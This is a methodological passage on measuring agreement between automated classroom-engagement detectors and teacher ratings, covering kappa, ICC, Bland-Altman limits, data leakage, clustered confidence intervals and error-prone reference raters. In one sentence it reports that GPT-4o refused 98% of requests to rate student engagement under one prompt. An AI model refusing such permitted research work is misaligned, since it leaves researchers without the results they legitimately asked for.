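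Krippendorff's alpha is useful when there are more than two raters or some ratings are missing. Like weighted kappa, it is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it has versions for unordered categories, ordered levels and numerical ratings. It calculates expected disagreement from all the ratings pooled, which treats the raters as interchangeable. That is reasonable for five annotators who followed the same instructions, but less so for a teacher and a camera system. For the 200 intervals in the livelier lesson, alpha is 0.17, the same as kappa to two decimal places, so switching to alpha does not remove the prevalence effect.

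When a scale has several categories, a single coefficient can hide a complete lack of agreement on one of them. *Measuring agreement among several raters* therefore advises calculating kappa for each category as well as for the whole scale.

### Vision-language models that favour one level

*Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (June 2026) shows why accuracy alone is not enough for ordered levels. The researchers gave general-purpose models one still frame from each of 300 DAiSEE clips and asked for an engagement level from 0 to 3. They included all 88 test clips available from the lower two levels combined and 106 from each of the upper two. They measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa.

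With one set of instructions, the model BLIP-VQA put all 300 clips in level 2. It was right for 106 of them, an accuracy of 35.3%, and its kappa was 0. In the full test set, where about 850 of 1,784 clips are at level 2, the same answer would have been right almost half the time, and kappa would still be 0.

GPT-4o reached its highest accuracy, 36.0%, when the instructions asked it to describe the student's face first. It refused 98% of the time with these instructions, and the researchers' software recorded each refusal as level 2. Its accuracy was 27.7% and 32.3% with the two sets of instructions that it followed.

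No model did much better than chance on individual students. The highest kappa was 0.10, for LLaVA-1.5, and when the researchers repeated that test, kappa ranged from 0.01 to 0.10. But for 1,168 images of whole classrooms, kappa reached 0.60 for CLIP and 0.58 for GPT-4o.

The results for whole classrooms are more promising, but nobody had rated engagement in those images. The researchers gave each student points for a coded behaviour, from 0 for using a phone or bowing the head to 3 for raising a hand, and averaged the points. The instructions that worked best for GPT-4o listed much the same behaviours with the same scores. With minimal instructions its kappa was only 0.15, so some of the improvement may have come from giving it the scoring rule. CLIP reached 0.60 with descriptions of mood and posture, which suggests that the rule doesn't explain everything. A classroom of students bent over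 their notes could get a low reference score, and a teacher can't use a score for the whole room to identify which student needs help.

These models were already old in 2026, and a single frame cannot show whether a student who looks away is back at work a second later. Newer tests with video have had mixed results. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Models to Detect Attention in Educational Videos*, Becquet, Lallé and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 1,033 segments of 20 seconds from a chemistry video that 70 undergraduates had watched. A red circle on the screen marked where the student was looking. The reference was the students' own ratings, which were "attentive" for 80.1% of the segments. The model matched these ratings about 60% of the time, so always answering "attentive" would have been about 20 percentage points more accurate.

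Becquet and colleagues also report macro recall, the average of the recall for the two categories. Any system that always gives the same answer scores 0.50, and the model's best result was 0.525. The published figures imply that it flagged about 41% of the inattentive segments and 36% of the attentive ones as inattentive, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.04. In earlier work, a conventional classifier trained on the same dataset had a higher F1 averaged over both categories, at 0.59 against the model's 0.50.

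Results look better for visible behaviour. Nasiar and colleagues got their kappa of 0.71 from recordings that showed a student's silly drawing on the screen, whereas a gaze trace gives only indirect evidence of whether someone is listening. But visible actions can also be difficult to identify. Abdelkawy and colleagues tested a video-language model without classroom training on 46 classroom clips, and it named the student's action correctly 52.1% of the time. The researchers mention that reading and writing are hard to tell apart, and a system has to make that distinction when Lena lowers her head.

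### Numerical scores

Some systems score engagement from 0 to 100 instead of assigning a category. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the share of variation in such scores that reflects real differences between the student-intervals being rated, rather than differences between raters or random error. The ICC has several versions, which can give quite different values.

Suppose the teacher scores five intervals 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the system scores each one ten points higher. The ICC for consistency is 1.00 because it ignores constant differences between raters. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.83 because it counts the ten-point gap as error. Both are single-rater ICCs. The absolute-agreement ICC for the average of teacher and system is 0.91, but it is the wrong figure here because nobody will use that average. Average-rater ICCs are appropriate when the average is the reference,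 as in the joystick ratings by Sümer and colleagues.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) is a good example of how to report agreement. It tested whether two AI models could predict how stimulating particular people would find short videos, and it specifies its coefficient as a single-measure, absolute-agreement ICC. The value was 0.14 for both models, compared with 0.29 between people. Readers need the human figure to judge how much of the models' low agreement was due to the difficulty of the task.

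ICC has a problem similar to the prevalence problem, because it depends on how much the students differ. If the teacher's five scores were 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62, and the system still scored each interval ten points higher, the absolute-agreement ICC would fall from 0.83 to 0.05, even though the difference between the system and the teacher would be the same as before.

Bland-Altman limits of agreement avoid this problem because they are expressed in the units of the scale. The investigator subtracts the teacher's score from the system's for each interval, then calculates the mean and standard deviation of the differences. The limits are the mean plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations, and they should contain about 95% of the differences if these are roughly normally distributed. The mean difference is ten points in both sets of five scores.

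With more realistic data, the mean difference might be 4 points and the standard deviation 10, giving limits of −15.6 and 23.6. A system score of 60 would then be compatible with a teacher's score from about 36 to 76. If the school wants to act on scores below 50, that range is far too wide, however high the ICC is. Plotting each difference against the average of the two scores will also show whether the system differs more from the teacher for students with low engagement.

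The method works only if both sources use the same units. If the teacher rates from 1 to 5 and the system reports a probability, subtracting one from the other makes no sense.

### Matching the statistic to the question

| Data | Question | Statistic | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more unordered categories | Do system and teacher match more often than chance predicts? | Cohen's kappa | Confusion matrix, percentage agreement and base rates |
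| A rare category, such as "disengaged" | How many cases does the system find, and how many alerts are right? | Recall and precision for that category | Results of always giving the common answer |
| A system score and a yes-or-no rating | Does the system score positive cases higher than negative ones? | AUC | Recall and precision at the cut-off the school will use |
| Ordered levels | How close are the two ratings? | Weighted kappa | Type of weights and percentage of exact matches |
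| Several human raters, some ratings missing | How consistent are the raters? | Krippendorff's alpha | Type of scale and agreement for each category |
| Numerical ratings from several people | How reliable is one rating, or the average? | ICC | Single or average; consistency or absolute agreement |
| Two numerical scores in the same units | How far apart can system and teacher be? | Bland-Altman limits | The largest difference the school can accept, set in advance |

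## Testing on new students and stating the uncertainty

Any of these statistics can be too high if the developers trained the system on students who are also in the test. The result can also look more precise than it is if the analysis treats 200 ratings of ten students as 200 independent observations.

### Recognising the student instead of the state

A developer with thousands of short clips may shuffle them and set a fifth aside for testing. Nearly every student then appears in both the training and test clips, so a model that can tell the students apart can use their identities to predict how engaged they are.

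Suppose a test includes 20 intervals from each of ten students, five of whom are engaged in 90% of their intervals and five in 30%. Software that merely recognised each face and gave every student their usual label would match 90 of the 100 ratings for the first five and 70 of the 100 for the others. That is 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.60, although the software cannot detect a change in any student's engagement. It would have no usual label to give a new student.

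Images make this shortcut easy. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* examined how CLIP, one of its models, represented 300 frames of students. Frames of the same student clustered together, and each cluster contained a mix of all four engagement levels. Apparently, faces, lighting and backgrounds differed much more between students than one student's face differed between attentive and bored moments.

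Overlapping time windows make the problem worse. In the system of Fragkiadakis and colleagues, neighbouring windows share nine of their ten seconds. If a developer splits such windows at random, most test windows will have a near-copy in the training data. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) measures the effect on sensor recordings split at random. When a new window started every 100 samples instead of every two, precision averaged over the categories fell by a median of 0.256. Some of that drop may be because wider spacing also leaves fewer windows to train on.

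A model can score much higher when data are split at random than when they are split by person. *Investigating Cross-Subject Generalization and Personalized Modeling in EEG-Based Cognitive Understanding Prediction* (Shannaq, Ali and AlMaqbali, 2026) used brain recordings to predict how well eight people understood educational videos. The best AUC was 1.00 when all 68,831 samples were split at random, but 0.66 on people left out of the training data. Models trained and tested on a single person reached at least 0.999, which the researchers take as a reason to build personal models. But samples from the same viewing may have been in both the training and test sets there too, so this figure may be inflated in the same way.

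Even when data are split by student, errors in the records can put the same student in both the training and test sets. *IMU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for wrist motion sensors, describes a dataset in which one participant appeared under two numbers, one in the training set and the other in the test set. Every model recognised that person's activities best, with 88% to 100% of clips correct, compared with 38% to 88% for the other five people in the test set.

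Such mistakes are common. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) finds that 41 of 128 standard datasets for classifying time series have test data that are not independent of the training data. A review described in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) found leaks of various kinds in at least 294 papers from 17 fields.

Developers can avoid the problem by putting all of a student's clips in either training or testing. They need a third group of students to choose a cut-off, a prompt or the best of several models, because a choice based on the test results makes those results look better. With few students, developers can use cross-validation: they leave out one student or a small group, train on the rest, test on those left out, and repeat until every student has been left out. A school should also ask whether the vendor has used its recordings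 in development, even unlabelled ones. *IMU-Bench* treats such exposure as a separate leak that can inflate results.

### How far the claim reaches

Splitting by student is enough for a claim about new students in the same classes, but classmates share a teacher, a room and a lesson. If Lena's data are in the training set and her classmate Omar's are in the test set, a model could learn that everybody was bored during a particular video and classify Omar correctly for that reason.

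| Kept apart in the test | What a good result supports | What training and test data still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | Very little about future lessons | Students, and often the same few seconds |
| Later lessons of the same students | Use with students whose labelled data the developer already has | Students, teacher and room |
| Students | Use with new students in these classes | Teacher, tasks, room and cameras |
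| Classes and their teachers | Use in new classes at this school | School, and usually equipment |
| Schools | Use in similar schools | Whatever the schools have in common |

Even without ideal data, researchers can state exactly which new cases their results cover. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) divides 32,593 course enrolments into training and test data. All seven course modules appear in both, so the paper limits its claim to new enrolments in courses that are already in the training data.

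For *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-Enabled Classrooms* (2016), Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues filmed 137 students aged about 13 to 15 playing a physics game in their school's computer room, while BROMP observers coded the students' emotional states. The researchers trained detectors on two-thirds of the students, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 150 times with different random splits. The detectors' AUC was 0.68 for engagement and 0.61 for boredom. Testing on different students on a different day lowered accuracy by less than 2%, though the school and the game were the same.

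Detectors performed worse on populations they had not been trained on. Bosch and colleagues describe earlier detectors that used software logs from urban, suburban and rural students. Those trained on all three groups had an average AUC of 0.65, but those trained on one group and applied to another averaged 0.52, barely better than guessing. The performance of Whitehill and colleagues' facial detector fell much less, from an AUC of 0.73 among Black students like those in its training data to 0.69 among White and Asian American students, of whom there were only eight.

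Abdelkawy and colleagues ran a more recent test in a second class. Their original data came from 11 students in three lectures of one course, and the new data came from eight other students in one lecture of another course. The average F1 across both categories, weighted by category size, fell from 0.88 to 0.83, while F1 for "disengaged" rose from 0.52 to 0.73.

The difference in base rate explains much of both changes. Experts rated 12% of the original two-minute segments as disengaged, compared with 35% of the new ones. With the original error rates, the weighted F1 in the new class would have been about 0.78 and the F1 for disengagement about 0.64, so the system did somewhat better than before. A variant that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to name the students' actions did not transfer as well. It wrongly flagged 11% of engaged segments in the first course and 38% in the second. Testing on one lecture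 can reveal such a failure, but it cannot show how much results usually vary between classes. A test in another school would be stricter.

### The uncertainty of a kappa of 0.70

A kappa from a sample is an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval shows roughly how far it might be from the value that a much larger study would find. If all 200 student-intervals in the balanced example were independent, the standard error of its kappa of 0.70 would be approximately

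√(*po*(1 − *po*)/*n*)/(1 − *pe*) = √(0.85 × 0.15/200)/0.50 = 0.05

and the interval would be 0.70 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.60 to 0.80.

But intervals from one student are not independent. If the system misreads Lena's note-taking once, it will probably do so again, so her tenth interval adds less information than the first interval of a new student. The design effect measures this loss:

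design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of intervals per student, and *r* is the correlation between intervals from the same student in whether the system and teacher agree. With 20 students rated ten times each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 200 ratings carry about as much information as 54 independent ones (200/3.7). The standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, and the confidence interval widens to about 0.51 to 0.89.

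The next table applies the same correlation to other designs. The second row is the original example, which had only ten students.

| Design | Ratings | Design effect | Interval around 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 students, one rating each | 200 | 1.0 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 10 students, 20 ratings each | 200 | 6.7 | 0.44 to 0.96 |
| 20 students, 10 ratings each | 200 | 3.7 | 0.51 to 0.89 |
| 20 students, 37 ratings each | 740 | 11.8 | 0.52 to 0.88 |
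| 74 students, 10 ratings each | 740 | 3.7 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

Adding 540 ratings of the same 20 students hardly narrows the confidence interval, but spreading those ratings over 54 new students halves its width. However long the recordings are, the equivalent number of independent ratings can't exceed the number of students divided by the correlation between ratings of the same student. Sümer and colleagues had 58,205 usable seconds of video from only 15 students. At a correlation of 0.3, those seconds would be equivalent to about 50 independent ratings.

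The true correlation is rarely known in advance, and the formula assumes that every student contributes equally. A bootstrap that resamples students avoids both problems:

1. Draw students at random from the test data, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample. Some students will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Keep all the intervals of each student drawn, and calculate kappa.
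3. Repeat this at least 2,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the kappas.

Resampling single intervals would again assume that they are independent. If the claim is about new classes, investigators should resample whole classes, because one teacher's leniency can affect every rating in a class. With only three or four classes, no bootstrap is reliable, and it is better to report the result for each class.

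Ten students are also too few. In the earlier example, the system was right about eight students every time and wrong about Lena and Omar in 15 of their 20 intervals each. About 11% of the bootstrap samples would include neither of them and give a kappa of 1, which means perfect agreement. The upper end of the bootstrap interval would therefore be 1.

### Stability is not the same as generalisation

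Papers often report a figure such as "0.78 ± 0.09", which looks like a confidence interval but may only describe how results varied between splits of the same data. In *Beyond peak accuracy*, Almuniri, Alhussian and colleagues (2026) studied this variation using 205 labelled instances from university courses that combined classroom and online work. Their models used facial expressions, forum posts and activity logs to classify engagement as low, moderate or high. The researchers divided the data into five parts, tested on each part in turn, and did this three times with different random seeds.

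Over the 15 tests, a combination of several neural networks had a mean kappa of 0.782, with a standard deviation of 0.089. The accuracy of one of the single networks ranged from 56.1% to 90.2%, depending on which part of the data it was tested on. Each part had only 41 instances, so the network got between 23 and 37 right. Always answering "moderate" would have been right about 29 times. A developer who published only the best split would have reported a misleadingly high accuracy.

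Almuniri and colleagues rightly insist on repeated tests, but they don't always follow their own advice. When they compare their system with earlier ones, they report an accuracy of 97.6%, which is what 40 correct answers out of 41 would produce. The average over all 15 tests was 90.1%.

The splits also kept the proportions of the three engagement levels similar, but the paper does not mention keeping students or classes separate between the training and test data. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test on a second dataset. The standard deviation therefore gives little indication of how results would vary at a new school. Some errors were also systematic and would recur each time the test was repeated on similar students. The best single network gave low scores to three students who did well but rarely posted in the forum, and high scores to two who clicked a great deal but learned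 little.

### Right about the class, wrong about the students

Some products report only the share of a class that is engaged. This figure can match the teacher's exactly even when the system labels the wrong students as engaged.

In a class of 30, the teacher and the system might each flag six students as disengaged, with only two students on both lists. Both then give a disengagement rate of 20%. They agree on 22 students, the two both flagged and the 20 neither flagged, so percentage agreement is 22/30, or 73%. Chance agreement is (0.20 × 0.20) + (0.80 × 0.80) = 0.68, so kappa is 0.17. Six students picked at random would include an average of 1.2 from the teacher's list.

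The class figure is right because the system missed four students and wrongly flagged four others, so the errors cancel out. A correct class figure may be good enough for a teacher who wants to know when to change the activity. *Zero-Shot* recommends analysing the whole scene first, partly because teachers scan the room rather than study single faces. But if a seating plan coloured the desks of the six flagged students, four of the coloured desks would be wrong.

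Validating a class-level score requires more lessons than it may seem, because thirty students at one moment provide only one class rate, and the automated rate can easily match the teacher's by chance. Investigators have to compare the rates at many moments, in several classes, and calculate the uncertainty from the number of classes.

### Matching the clocks

A small timing error can make a good system look poor. Suppose students stay in the same state from one ten-second interval to the next 80% of the time, and a clock error pairs each system label with the teacher's rating for the following interval. A system whose true agreement is 85% would then appear to agree on (0.85 × 0.80) + (0.15 × 0.20) = 71% of intervals. In a balanced sample, kappa would fall from 0.70 to 0.42.

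Bosch and colleagues synchronised the observers' phones and the classroom computers through internet time servers. They tried windows of three to 20 seconds of video before each observation. Three seconds worked best for delight and 12 for confusion, possibly because a delighted expression passes quickly. Investigators who try several windows or time shifts should choose among them using only the training students' data. Otherwise they can raise agreement just by searching for the best match.

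A visible event at a recorded time, for example a clap in front of the camera, is an easy way to check that the clocks agree. Doing this at both the start and the end of the lesson also shows whether one clock is running faster than the other.

### Students whom the camera loses

Bosch and colleagues discarded 34% of their observations because poor lighting, turned heads, hands on faces and rapid movement prevented the software from registering a face. This changed the sample slightly, with engaged concentration falling from 77.6% to 74.7% of observations and delight rising from 2.3% to 2.9%.

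The loss can matter much more if it is concentrated among disengaged students. In the balanced example, the system found 85 of the 100 disengaged intervals, a recall of 0.85. Suppose there were 40 more intervals without a visible face, and the teacher rated 30 of them disengaged. Recall would still be 0.85 for the intervals with a visible face, but across the whole class the system would have found only 85 of 130 disengaged intervals, or 65%.

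Both figures belong in the report, along with the share of intervals scored for each student. If a student sits behind a taller classmate and has no score for half the lesson, the system has not been validated for that student, however good the average agreement is. Filling the gaps with the most common label is worse than leaving them blank, because it makes missing data look like agreement.

### Results from real lessons

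Sümer and colleagues used only the seconds in which their software could both find and identify the student's face. They had already chosen their 15 students partly for their visibility, so their results come from favourable conditions. Even so, a standard face-analysis program could process only about 30% to 40% of the faces with high confidence. They therefore trained two networks on other image collections, one to estimate head pose and one to recognise expressions, and used what these had learned as features.

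They built separate classifiers for seven students in Grade 8 and eight in Grade 12, always testing on a student left out of training. The reference labels were joystick ratings sorted into three levels. The highest of the ten AUCs in each grade was 0.620 for Grade 8 and 0.720 for Grade 12, and the average over both grades was 0.623. In Grade 12, one of the better classifiers recognised only 9.9% of the seconds with low engagement and labelled 45.8% of them "high", so it would have been little help to a teacher looking for disengaged students.

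The researchers then adapted the classifiers to each student. The software picked the 60 seconds with the least certain predictions and added the human labels for those seconds to the training data. This raised AUC by 0.084 on average, with gains between 0.03 and 0.29, but recognition of low engagement in Grade 12 rose to only 18.5%. The average improvement is large for a few minutes of labelling, but it no longer describes performance on a new student, because a school would get it only if somebody rated every student first. Neighbouring seconds of video are also very similar, so a test on a later lesson would be more convincing.

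These results are from 2021, and newer models may do better with the same videos, but better software may not help if the sensor measures something other than what the observers rate. In *Reading the Room*, DiSalvo, Bandaru and colleagues (2022) gave wristbands to 11 students in eight university computer science lectures. The wristbands measured electrodermal activity, small changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, which reflect arousal. Trained observers in the room rated the students' emotional engagement. The researchers were surprised to find no significant correlation between the ratings and the electrodermal activity.

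A sample of 11 students is too small to rule out a modest relationship. If the analysis had used one average per student, only a correlation above about 0.60 would have been significant. A student can also be calm and absorbed, or agitated about something unrelated to the lecture, so skin conductance and observed engagement could differ even if both measurements were accurate. The finding still raises doubts about the approach in *Validation of video engagement assessments using electrodermal activity*, which treats skin conductance as an objective indicator of engagement and uses it to check a video measure in 12 secondary students.

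*EduGage* (Leng, Eyal and colleagues, 2026) used many more sensors than DiSalvo's study. It recorded 16 university students' heart activity, brain activity, skin conductance, movement and gaze while they watched instructional videos alone in a laboratory. About once a minute, the students rated from 1 to 5 how difficult it had been to pay attention. On students left out of training, the best model was within one level of the rating 83% of the time. This is a lenient test, because a model that always answered 3 would pass it for every rating from 2 to 4. With the scale reduced to two categories, accuracy was 71% and the F1 score averaged over both categories was 0.63. None of these figures measures agreement with a teacher or an observer.

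## What agreement with a fallible rater can show

Even when a system is tested on new students and the result has a valid confidence interval, that result measures only how well the system matches the reference ratings. Errors in those ratings can make the system look better or worse than it is.

### When the teacher and the system both make mistakes

Suppose every student-interval has a correct label, "engaged" or "disengaged", and half of them are truly engaged. The system is right with probability *s* and the teacher with probability *t*, whichever label is correct, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because with two categories there is only one wrong label to give:

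expected agreement = *s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *t*)

If the teacher is right 80% of the time and the system 90%, they agree on 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 of the intervals. Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.48.

| Accuracy of the system | Agreement with a teacher who is right 80% of the time | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.60 |

The perfect system's kappa counts as only "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, although the teacher made every one of the errors.

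If we knew the teacher's accuracy, we could solve the formula for *s*. Agreement of 74% implies a system accuracy of 90% if the teacher is right 80% of the time, but 98% if the teacher is right 75% of the time, and 84% if the teacher is right 85% of the time. Nobody knows a teacher's accuracy on single moments that precisely, so the calculation gives a range at best.

Rare categories make the problem worse. Suppose only 20 of 200 intervals are truly disengaged. The same teacher would mark 16 of them as disengaged, along with 36 of the 180 engaged ones. A perfect system would flag only the 20. Agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would fall to 0.35, and the system's apparent recall would be 0.31, because it flagged only 16 of the 52 intervals the teacher marked as disengaged. Real teachers probably raise fewer false alarms in a class that is mostly working, but even a modest error rate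 on the common category can produce more false labels than correct ones in the rare category.

### Shared errors

No system whose errors are independent of the teacher's can be expected to agree with this teacher on more than 80% of intervals. The system in the balanced example agreed with its teacher on 85%. Unless chance in the sample raised that figure, either that teacher was right at least 85% of the time or the system repeated some of the teacher's errors. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) similarly warns that a classifier that scores above a reasonable model of a human may have learned the noise in the labels.

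If a teacher's labels are right 80% of the time, a system that copied all of them would agree with the teacher 100% of the time but also be right only 80% of the time. Partial copying can also mislead. If a system is right 80% of the time and repeats more than half of the teacher's errors, it will match the teacher more often than a perfect system would, which is 80% of the time. If it repeats three-quarters of them, agreement reaches 90%.

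A model trained on a teacher's labels can easily learn the teacher's mistakes, because nothing in the training separates correct labels from mistaken ones. Occasionally pressing the wrong button does little harm, since those errors are unrelated to what the camera recorded and mostly cancel out with enough examples. But if the teacher marks every student with a lowered head as disengaged, the model learns to predict that label from head angle. A test against the same teacher's ratings then counts those predictions as correct, even when all the students are new.

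Reidsma and Carletta (2008) demonstrated the difference in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* using simulated data, for which they knew the correct labels. They created 3,000 cases with five possible labels, corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the cases. They tested it on the other 1,000 twice, first against the corrupted labels, as a real study would have to, and then against the correct ones.

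When the simulated coder made random mistakes, the network agreed more with the correct labels than with the coder's, so the usual test against the coder's labels underestimated its accuracy. When the coder overused one label, the network learned to do the same, and the test overestimated its accuracy once reliability between coders was low enough. That threshold was a kappa of about 0.55 when the input predicted the correct label very well, but it could be above 0.8 when the input was a weak predictor. Faces and posture seem to be fairly weak predictors of engagement in real lessons, so a high kappa between raters does little to protect developers from overestimating accuracy.

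Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for such patterns by taking only the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether their labels are related. This test needs at least three categories, because with two, one rater's label on a disputed item determines the other's. For a two-category scale, investigators can check whether one rater nearly always gives the lower rating and whether the disputed intervals share a visible feature, such as a lowered head. Neither method can find an error that both raters make.

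A system can make the same errors as a rater without being trained on that rater's labels if both rely on the same visible cue. Comparing the system with a rater who had different information is a better test. For example, if the system was trained on labels from silent video, a teacher who heard the discussion is less likely to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

### Human agreement is not a ceiling

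Developers sometimes describe agreement between people as the most that a system could achieve. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

A system can agree with each of two teachers more often than the teachers agree with each other. If both teachers label intervals as engaged or not engaged, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree with each other on 68% of intervals. A perfect system agrees with each of them on 80%, because only the teacher's errors cause disagreement.

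*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports the same result for systems that learned from imperfect labels. In the first simulation, two annotators gave noisy answers based on a single variable. Each labelled half of 1,000 training cases, and both labelled 100 test cases. Over 100 repetitions, the average kappa was 0.16 between the two annotators and about 0.35 between the model and an annotator. The model always chose the likelier answer, while the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one.

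The model's advantage grew when one annotator was stricter than the other, because it learned a standard between the two and so was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. It could still fall short of human agreement when it lacked information the annotators used. For example, a camera system without sound could fall short if its human raters can hear which students are answering questions. Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems, from six papers, that exceeded human agreement.

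Exceeding the level of agreement between human raters doesn't prove that a system is accurate, though. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) explains a high score on one set of brain recordings by noting that a model can learn to copy the judgement of a single rater or team. Other experts might have labelled the same recordings differently.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, worked out what agreement implies about accuracy when nobody knows the correct labels. Their first result is an upper bound on the raters' accuracy. If two equally accurate teachers agree on 68% of intervals, neither can be right more than √0.68, or about 82%, of the time. This assumes that each teacher is at least as likely to be right when the other is right as when the other is wrong.

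The second result is that the system's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the reference, provided that, when the reference is wrong, the system gives the correct label at least as often as it repeats the error. Under this condition, a system that agreed on 88% of intervals with a reference combining several such teachers' ratings would be more accurate than the average teacher. But with two categories, the condition means that the system repeats no more than half of the reference's errors, which is hard to guarantee if it was trained on the same teachers' ratings.

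Comparing a system's agreement with the teacher to a human observer's is still useful when a school wants to know whether the system could replace a second human rater. If the system and a trained observer match the teacher about equally often on the same new student-intervals, the school loses little agreement by using the system, provided the observer's ratings are good enough for the school's purpose. The school should also compare the kinds of errors, because the observer might misjudge a few intervals from every student while the system misjudges nearly all of one student's.

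Agreement between a system and teachers can be fairly compared with agreement between teachers only if both are measured against the same reference. A system that is right 80% of the time agrees with one equally accurate teacher on 68% of intervals, but with the majority of three such teachers on 74%. A vendor could compare that 74% with the 68% agreement between two teachers and claim that the system beats human agreement, even though it is no more accurate than any one of the teachers.

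### Averaging and correcting

Adding raters is one way to improve the reference. If three teachers are each right in 80% of intervals and their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of intervals and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%.

The difficulty is that teachers' errors may not be independent. Suppose 10% of intervals show students taking notes with their heads down, and every teacher misreads those. If each teacher is right on 89% of the rest, with independent errors, individual accuracy is still 80%, but the majority of three is right only 87% of the time. Adding more teachers cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

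For numerical ratings, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* raters from *r*, the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r*/(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The Spearman-Brown formula can also estimate the reliability of a single rater from that of an average of several. For the joystick ratings by Sümer and colleagues, the two-rater reliability of 0.77 gives 0.77/(2 − 0.77), or about 0.63, for one rater. An average of four raters would reach about 0.87, and it would take six to reach 0.90. The formula assumes that the extra raters are as good as the first two and that all the raters' errors are independent, so it counts any bias they share as reliability.

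Correction for attenuation estimates how strongly a system's scores would correlate with ratings free of random error. Investigators divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If a system's scores correlate 0.50 with averaged ratings whose reliability is 0.77, the corrected correlation is 0.50/√0.77 = 0.57. Investigators should not correct for the system's own random error, because that error will remain in the scores the school uses.

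This correction also assumes that the system's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. If the system has learned the raters' habits, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further. For example, a correlation of 0.82 with a single rater whose reliability is 0.63 is corrected to 1.03, which is impossible for a correlation. Such a result suggests shared errors or an underestimate of the rater's reliability. The uncorrected correlation belongs in the report as well.

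### Estimating accuracy without the correct labels

Latent-class models treat the correct label as unknown and estimate it together with each rater's error rates. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority label, and estimates how often each rater departs from it. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Later versions also estimate how difficult each item is.

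With three raters and some assumptions about their errors, agreement alone can reveal accuracy. Suppose a teacher and an observer agree on 68% of intervals, and the system agrees with each of them on 74%. If errors are symmetric and independent, the only better-than-guessing accuracies that fit these figures are 80% for the teacher, 80% for the observer and 90% for the system. Two raters would not be enough, because many pairs of accuracies could produce the same agreement figure.

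Now suppose that all three are right 80% of the time, but the observer and the system both rely heavily on head position. They share most of their errors and agree with each other on 90% of intervals, while the teacher agrees with each of them on 68%. The same calculation would estimate accuracy at about 95% for the observer and the system and 70% for the teacher. The teacher would be rated the worst of three equally accurate raters because the teacher's errors are different. Before using such a model, investigators need to know which raters share information, training or labels, because they can't test the independence assumption from the data with only three raters and two categories.

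### Whether engagement has one true label

The calculations so far assume that each student-interval has one correct label. Many researchers who study annotation doubt that this is always so. *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the issue with photographs of animals. People readily agree on whether an animal is a cat or a dog, but less readily on whether it is calm, neutral or playful. Researchers who favour prescriptive annotation want everyone to apply one definition, so they count a different answer as an error. Those who favour descriptive annotation accept several valid answers and treat disagreement as information.

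Chew and colleagues propose finding out why raters disagree. If raters mostly have trouble with the same items, it is reasonable to assume a single shared label. But if some raters are consistently stricter, or certain pairs regularly accept each other's reasoning, individual standards may describe the ratings better.

Chew and colleagues tried this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged everyone's answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for slightly more variation than differences between items (1.16 against 0.94 on the model's scale), and particular pairings of annotator and judge added 0.23. The researchers conclude that individual standards fit these data better. The evidence is fairly weak, because the two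 main figures are close and four people are too few to measure differences between judges precisely. The researchers also concede that two annotators may agree regularly just because they use the same shortcut.

Some questions about engagement have one correct answer. Omar was either thinking about the heart diagram or not, just as he was either writing or not, even if no observer can find out what he was thinking. Raters who disagree about his thoughts lack information, and a majority vote won't provide it. But whether quiet listening deserves a 3 or a 4 is partly a matter of convention. Two teachers can interpret Omar's behaviour in the same way and still score it differently, and neither is mistaken if the school has no rule for choosing between the scores.

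Asking people to rate the same intervals twice helps to separate different standards from noise. If two teachers each repeat their own ratings but still differ from one another, they probably have different standards. If they contradict their own earlier ratings as often as they contradict each other's, the ratings are noisy. *Consistency is Key* (2023) notes that researchers rarely report this self-agreement. Mozetič and colleagues did report it, and found that it was higher than agreement between annotators in all but one of their datasets.

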